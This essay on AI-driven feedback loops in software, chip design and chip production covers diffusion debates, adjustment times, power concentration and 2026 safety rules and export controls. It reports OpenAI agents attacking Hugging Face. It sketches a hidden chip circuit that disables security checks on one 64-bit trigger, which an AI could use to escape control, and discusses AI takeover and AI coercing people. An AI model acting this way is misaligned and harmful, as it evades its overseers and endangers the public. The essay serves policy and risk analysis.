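| Loop | Who has to adopt AI | What could still slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI developers | Computing power for experiments, and training time |
| Chip technology | Chip designers, chipmakers and makers of chipmaking machines | Test wafers, manufacturing time and caution about new processes |
| Chip production | All of these, plus mines, builders, robot makers and power companies | Construction, permits, electricity and unreliable robots |

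The reply is weakest for software, where a company can use a new system the day it is ready. Circuit design is nearly as quick to change, as AMD's use of OpenAI's circuits suggests. But a better circuit still has to be made in a fab, and a new fab needs land, power and official approval. The chip production loop involves so many industries that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to most of it.

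Every loop also needs money. If ordinary businesses take decades to earn much from AI, they may not spend enough on it to finance ever more chips and robots. Investors can cover the gap for some years, as they do now, but probably not for 40. But customers can spend a lot on AI long before they reorganise their work around it, as factories bought electric motors for decades before they changed their layout.

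These bottlenecks could end an acceleration early, but nobody has shown that they will. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), in which Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the software loop, considers shortages of data, computing power and experiments. It finds the evidence for each less than overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether slow change is normal change

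*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts much of the argument about diffusion, including that organisations change slowly and that benchmarks can overstate how useful AI is. But it argues that slow adoption reveals more about the institutions than about the technology. A change could take 50 years and still differ fundamentally from electrification, because AI can do some of the thinking, whereas earlier machines helped people carry out their own ideas.

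The essay also criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of people with machines. They argue that people who use AI should count as a unit, and that AI will not be more intelligent than such a unit in any useful sense. Any improvement in AI then also improves the human side of the comparison. In chess, people kept praising teams of humans and programs even as the human contribution shrank, and the essay dates the end of that contribution to around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most work to differ from chess, because calculation speed matters less and no one can predict some of the outcomes.

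The critique is right that "slow" and "normal" are different claims, but slowness matters a great deal to whether people can adapt, even if the outcome is unprecedented. If it takes 50 years for robots to take over most work, parents can advise their children to choose different careers, but if it takes five, people will lose careers they have already trained for.

### What adoption figures can show

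Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between having access to AI and using it. They cite a study from August 2024, in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The study put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which corresponds to AI making each of those hours 25 per cent more productive.

Their guide gives further examples. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

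These figures are at least one to two years old, and AI has become much more capable since. The 2026 evidence on programming is more relevant to chip design, because engineers in both fields write code that software can test. Narayanan reports that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies and teams. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their customers are much better off. By default, he expects the same for AI research.

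*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that surveys of adults leave out companies that build AI into their own systems, and probably miss the heaviest users. For a hardware loop, this is a serious gap. Suppose that 100,000 of the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States design chips, robots or AI models (an invented figure), and that they start using AI for all their work. They would raise the national share of work hours by

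100,000 ÷ 160,000,000 ≈ 0.06%

which a survey would hardly detect. Low national adoption is therefore compatible with a fast loop. The figures are more useful for judging how soon customers' spending could finance more hardware, and how far the rest of the economy has begun to adjust.

### How long it takes to adjust

The table compares some adjustment times with two estimates of how long an automated economy could take to double its output. The first, one year, is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for robots. The second, three years, is Binder's figure for an economy in which factories keep today's hours and people consume part of the output. The times for standards and apprenticeships are typical values.

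| Adjustment | Time | Growth at one doubling a year | Growth at one doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing an international technical standard | About 3 years | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years, 2021 to 2024 | 10-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Apprenticeship in a skilled trade | About 4 years | 16-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Clinical trials of a new treatment | 10 to 15 years | 1,000- to 33,000-fold | 10- to 32-fold |
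| Electrifying factories to 50 per cent | About 40 years | 10^12-fold | 10,000-fold |

If the economy doubled every three years, it would be two and a half times as large by the time an apprentice qualified. That would be a huge change by historical standards, but perhaps one that people could manage. If the economy doubled every year, it would be 16 times as large by then, and the trade might no longer exist. The trillion-fold figure has no practical meaning, because robots would run out of energy on Earth long before the economy grew that much.

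Neither rate applies yet, since both assume that machines can do almost all the work of making machines. Until they can, people have time to prepare. Narayanan recommends investing in what becomes more valuable as automation spreads, such as training and energy infrastructure, and making society more resilient to unpredicted shocks. He and Kapoor admit that reform can be very slow even when the need is obvious. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology.

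Slow institutions also delay these feedback loops. A permit that takes two years delays a chip factory by two years, which gives workers and legislators more time to adapt. But it doesn't delay a new algorithm or a circuit that an existing factory can make.

Starting early matters most when growth is accelerating. In the faster robot scenario, robots go from doing 0.2 per cent of the world's work to 5 per cent in 3.3 years, about as long as the EU took to pass its AI Act. To have a similar law in force by the end of that period, legislators would have to propose it when robots did 0.2 per cent of the work and few voters had encountered one.

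## What could go wrong if the loops run fast, and where they can be slowed

Even institutions that could eventually adapt to a fast loop may be unable to prevent lasting damage in the meantime. Four dangers matter most for hardware. Each requires several steps in sequence, so people could prevent the harm by stopping any one step.

### Less time to test each generation

Better chips shorten training runs, so new AI models can arrive more often. Testing doesn't speed up as much, because people have to look into strange results and decide whether a model is safe. If a company shortens its tests to keep up with rivals, it may miss a fault in a model that then helps design the next model and chip.

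If training takes 12 weeks and testing takes four, testing is a quarter of each round. If new chips cut training to three weeks, testing takes four of the seven weeks, and developers are more tempted to shorten it. There were signs of this before hardware loops played any part. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI gave testers less than a week to check a major model. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

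Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes what a missed fault could lead to. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This estimate is one chief executive's judgement.

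The danger depends on whether companies wait, and some do. Anthropic, for example, has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Chip manufacturing also leaves time for testing. Wafers spend about four months in the fab, and a company can use that time to test the model that designed the chip, though it could also use it to train another model.

### Circuits that people understand less well

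Architect Labs says its AI system needed less than two weeks to produce Redwood from a specification. If such a design had a million lines of code and an engineer could review 200 an hour (both invented figures), reading it would take 5,000 hours, or about 60 engineers working full-time for two weeks. A company might check only the test results instead. A mistake the tests missed could then reach tape-out, and every chip made from the design would have it.

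A hidden function would be worse, such as a circuit that switches off a chip's security checks whenever it receives one particular 64-bit number. Random tests would almost certainly never include that number. Such a circuit could be useful to an intruder who had tampered with the design agent, or to an AI system trying to escape control. The AI-designed chips described above show no sign of a hidden function.

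Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI sees a similar danger in AI research generally. As AI does more of the work, people may struggle to follow or direct it and may lose practical control over how AI develops.

Verification is the best place to intervene, because a program can check that a circuit works without an explanation of why it works. Equivalence checks work well for rewritten circuits, but a completely new architecture needs tests from a source other than the AI system that designed it.

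### A country or company that outgrows its rivals

A country that automates its industry first could build more factories, and therefore more weapons, than anyone else. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The country would need no workers to make its weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so a small population would no longer limit its military power.

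The gap widens if growth keeps speeding up. The table compares a leader with a rival that follows the same path one year later. In the last column, the first doubling takes a year, and costs halve with every three doublings, which is within the range Davidson and Hadshar expect for robots.

| Years since the leader started | Leader's output relative to the rival's, one doubling a year | Leader's output relative to the rival's, shorter and shorter doublings |
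|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 2 times | 3.6 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 10 times |

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the leading country in AI could dominate the world this way without attacking anyone. That country might eventually produce over 99 per cent of the world's output, but Forethought concludes that this would happen only if the country tried hard to achieve it.

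The weak point is the assumption that the lead lasts. The rival in the table learns only from its own factories, but a real one could also buy robots, hire engineers or steal designs. RAND, an American research organisation, describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, and another in which the leader entrenches its position permanently. One comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets would leak less once AI did the research, because no people would know them. But it still makes the outcome depend on the leader having a sizeable head start and not facing a military attack or a very strict trade embargo.

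A company might try the same thing by selling AI services and using the income to buy materials and build robot factories. It would also need a government that let it keep the factories.

Automation could change the balance of power inside countries too. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got its income and defence from machines could ignore its people, as some oil-rich governments already do. He doesn't consider this inevitable, because the same machines can build houses and hospitals.

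### AI that no longer depends on human workers

People can stop today's AI if they stop running the power stations and factories it needs. If robots did all of this work, an AI system whose goals conflicted with people's could survive without human help. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth would make a takeover possible sooner.

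In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee of the publication *Understanding AI* disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

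Lee argues that machines spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the discussion, he saw Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that bring people lunch, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He expects a similar delay for humanoids, with 10 to 20 years between the first one with all of a person's physical abilities and a stock of 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

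A rough calculation supports that range. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, factories are making humanoids at a rate of 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. The table shows how long building Lee's numbers would take from that starting point.

| Growth of yearly output | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 9 years | 12 years |
| Doubles every two years | 15 years | 22 years |

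The calculation ignores wear, which Lee considers a major problem. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor failed would not be economically viable.

Cotra replies that humanoids already exist and that their main weakness is probably their software. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful, and the 10 to 20 years may already have begun. Lee thinks their bodies aren't good enough either, particularly their hands.

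They also disagree about know-how. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work because automating it would be profitable. She also thinks a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the know-how by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would speed up the fabs much, because he assumes machines already do most of the routine work.

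The number of people AI still needs may matter more than whether it needs any. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, but thinks a large AI population might eventually need only thousands, whom it could coerce or persuade to help. Lee thinks it would need many more, because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, someone has to be at that mine. He does think AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can replace them, but hopes people would refuse.

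The case for this danger is weakest on those last few physical tasks. The trials with Nvidia's server trays and the people still working in UBTech's plant fit Lee's view for now, but they can't settle a ten-year forecast that relies on much better AI. Cotra also considers a route without humanoids, in which AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee thinks these could take decades to develop.

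### Who would control each loop

Forethought argues that a software loop would concentrate power, whereas a loop that included hardware would spread it.

| What drives AI progress | Who controls it | Countries most likely to take part | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence from chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Lower |
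| Software, chip technology and chip production | All of these, plus mining, construction and energy companies | Also China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

A company that already has the most chips and the best algorithms needs little from anyone else in the first case, but in the third it also needs memory from South Korea, lithography machines from the Netherlands and many other things.

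The argument is weaker for the chip industry than the list of countries suggests, because ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Power would be spread across more countries but still held by very few firms, and those firms would mainly have the power to block others. ASML could refuse to deliver a machine, but doing so would not give the company or the Dutch public a say in how anyone used the AI.

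A supplier's veto may not last. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* argues that lithography and chipmaking become more valuable as AI improves, but that the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to build up its own industry. If the software loop ran first, as Forethought expects, the loop's owner might use the resulting AI to design replacements for ASML's machines, though building them would still take time.

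Spreading power also doesn't necessarily give it to democracies. Forethought thinks authoritarian countries might have an advantage in chip production because they can expand industry quickly. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that such a country loses the race to build advanced AI but still wins the industrial race.

### Why hardware is easier to slow than software

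Improving hardware takes longer than improving an algorithm and leaves more evidence. A developer can improve an algorithm in an existing data centre, and outsiders may see nothing unusual.

| Step | What outsiders can see | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new AI model | Little, if the chips are already running | About 3 months |
| Rewriting a circuit | Nothing before tape-out | Hours to weeks |
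| Making and installing a new chip | Orders at a few fabs, and deliveries | 8 to 16 months |
| Building a fab | A construction site, power lines and machine deliveries | Years |
| Building a robot factory | A construction site and large orders for reducers and other parts | 6 to 12 months in China, often 2 years or more in the West |

Governments can intervene at each physical step, for example by refusing an export licence for a lithography machine, delaying a fab's electricity connection or inspecting a robot factory. They have almost no chance to intervene while a chip is being designed, because an AI system rewriting a multiplier circuit runs on a server like any other program. The practical place to intervene is tape-out, when the design goes to one of a few factories.

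These measures slow growth without reversing it. A country that can't buy new chips can keep using the ones it has, and better software can still make them more useful. Refusing to repair chipmaking machines would have a faster effect than refusing to sell new ones, because fabs rely on ASML for maintenance.

Robot production has no equivalent of ASML. Many companies could learn to make reducers, and China already makes most of the world's humanoids. Binder doubts that anyone could stop an automated economy for long. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, factories would move to the next, and that a country that allowed them would soon be much richer than one that didn't. His argument is strongest for ordinary manufacturing. Only a few firms can make leading-edge chips, so a country can't simply move that industry across a border.

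### What limits exist in late 2026

AI companies' own limits mostly concern their models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. The framework tracks self-improvement, among other capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that a model's ability to copy itself is only a research category.

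One sign that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement is that new generations of AI arrive five times as fast for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this is too late. If "several months" means seven, then

7 months × 5 = 35 months

or almost three years of progress takes place before the alarm goes off. The critique adds that OpenAI doesn't define a generation precisely and that outside evaluators did not check this category for GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company has begun to revise the framework.

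Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the previous period, which is close to that threshold. Whether it meets the threshold depends on the baseline and on how long the faster pace lasts.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called on governments to control the pace of AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence for the letter's claim that AI research is moving rapidly towards full automation, but they were less sure how much this would speed up progress.

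Amodei took up the idea in September and proposed laws in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, including independent audits and a speed limit on self-improvement. The limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop its successor, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic already waits 14 days. If training takes three months, a 90-day wait could at most halve the speed of the loop, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

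OpenAI made its own proposal soon afterwards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time AI passed an agreed limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet said what that limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

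Export controls apply directly to hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and ASML's EUV machines are also under export controls. Three more bills are close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, which would target smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass.

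The MATCH Act goes furthest in using the supply chain. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), it covers older lithography machines as well as EUV, and the American government would normally refuse licences to repair or update machines at certain Chinese fabs. Allies would have 150 days to agree to similar rules, with a possible 90-day extension.

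| Measure | Does it cover chip design? | Does it cover robot design? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's self-improvement category | Only through its effect on the pace of AI progress | No |
| Anthropic's threshold | Only through its effect on the pace of AI progress | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Not specifically | No |
| Waiting period for new models | Not specifically | No |
| OpenAI's shared safety checks | Not specifically | No |
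| Export controls and the three bills | They restrict chips and equipment for China, not AI's design work | No |

An AI system could therefore redesign a GPU or a robot's gearbox without crossing any of the companies' self-improvement thresholds. The export controls would slow a hardware loop in China but not one in the United States or Taiwan.

### What slowing down would cost

Companies that act carefully give up some computing power and time. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent extra computing power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". Amodei thinks American developers are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. Meanwhile, Google released four new models between mid-October and late November.

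Amodei opposes a complete pause because he thinks it would be impossible to achieve and would deprive people of AI's benefits. He also doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Davidson and Hadshar expect cheap robot labour to reduce hunger and disease, and slower hardware progress would delay those benefits.

Others object to who would set the pace. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects that rules only large companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants regulation but doesn't trust the industry to police itself, especially when Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow. Mowshowitz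 supports Amodei's principles but warns in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could satisfy audits and risk reports on paper without becoming safer.

The main argument against export controls is that they encourage China to build its own supply chain. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, makes this argument about the MATCH Act, which the Dutch government is trying to stop. Both have an interest in the outcome, since ASML expects about 20 per cent of its sales this year to come from China. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the three bills with the strict American export rules for satellites that he voted for in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded to those rules by selling satellites without American parts.

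He also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. That is weak evidence that scarcity alone drove Huawei's growth, because American officials were also approving chip exports to China. They approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records cited in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), though some may not have arrived. China has reasons to build its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. Stricter controls could strengthen those reasons, so they might slow China's hardware loop for some years but leave China less dependent on foreign suppliers afterwards.
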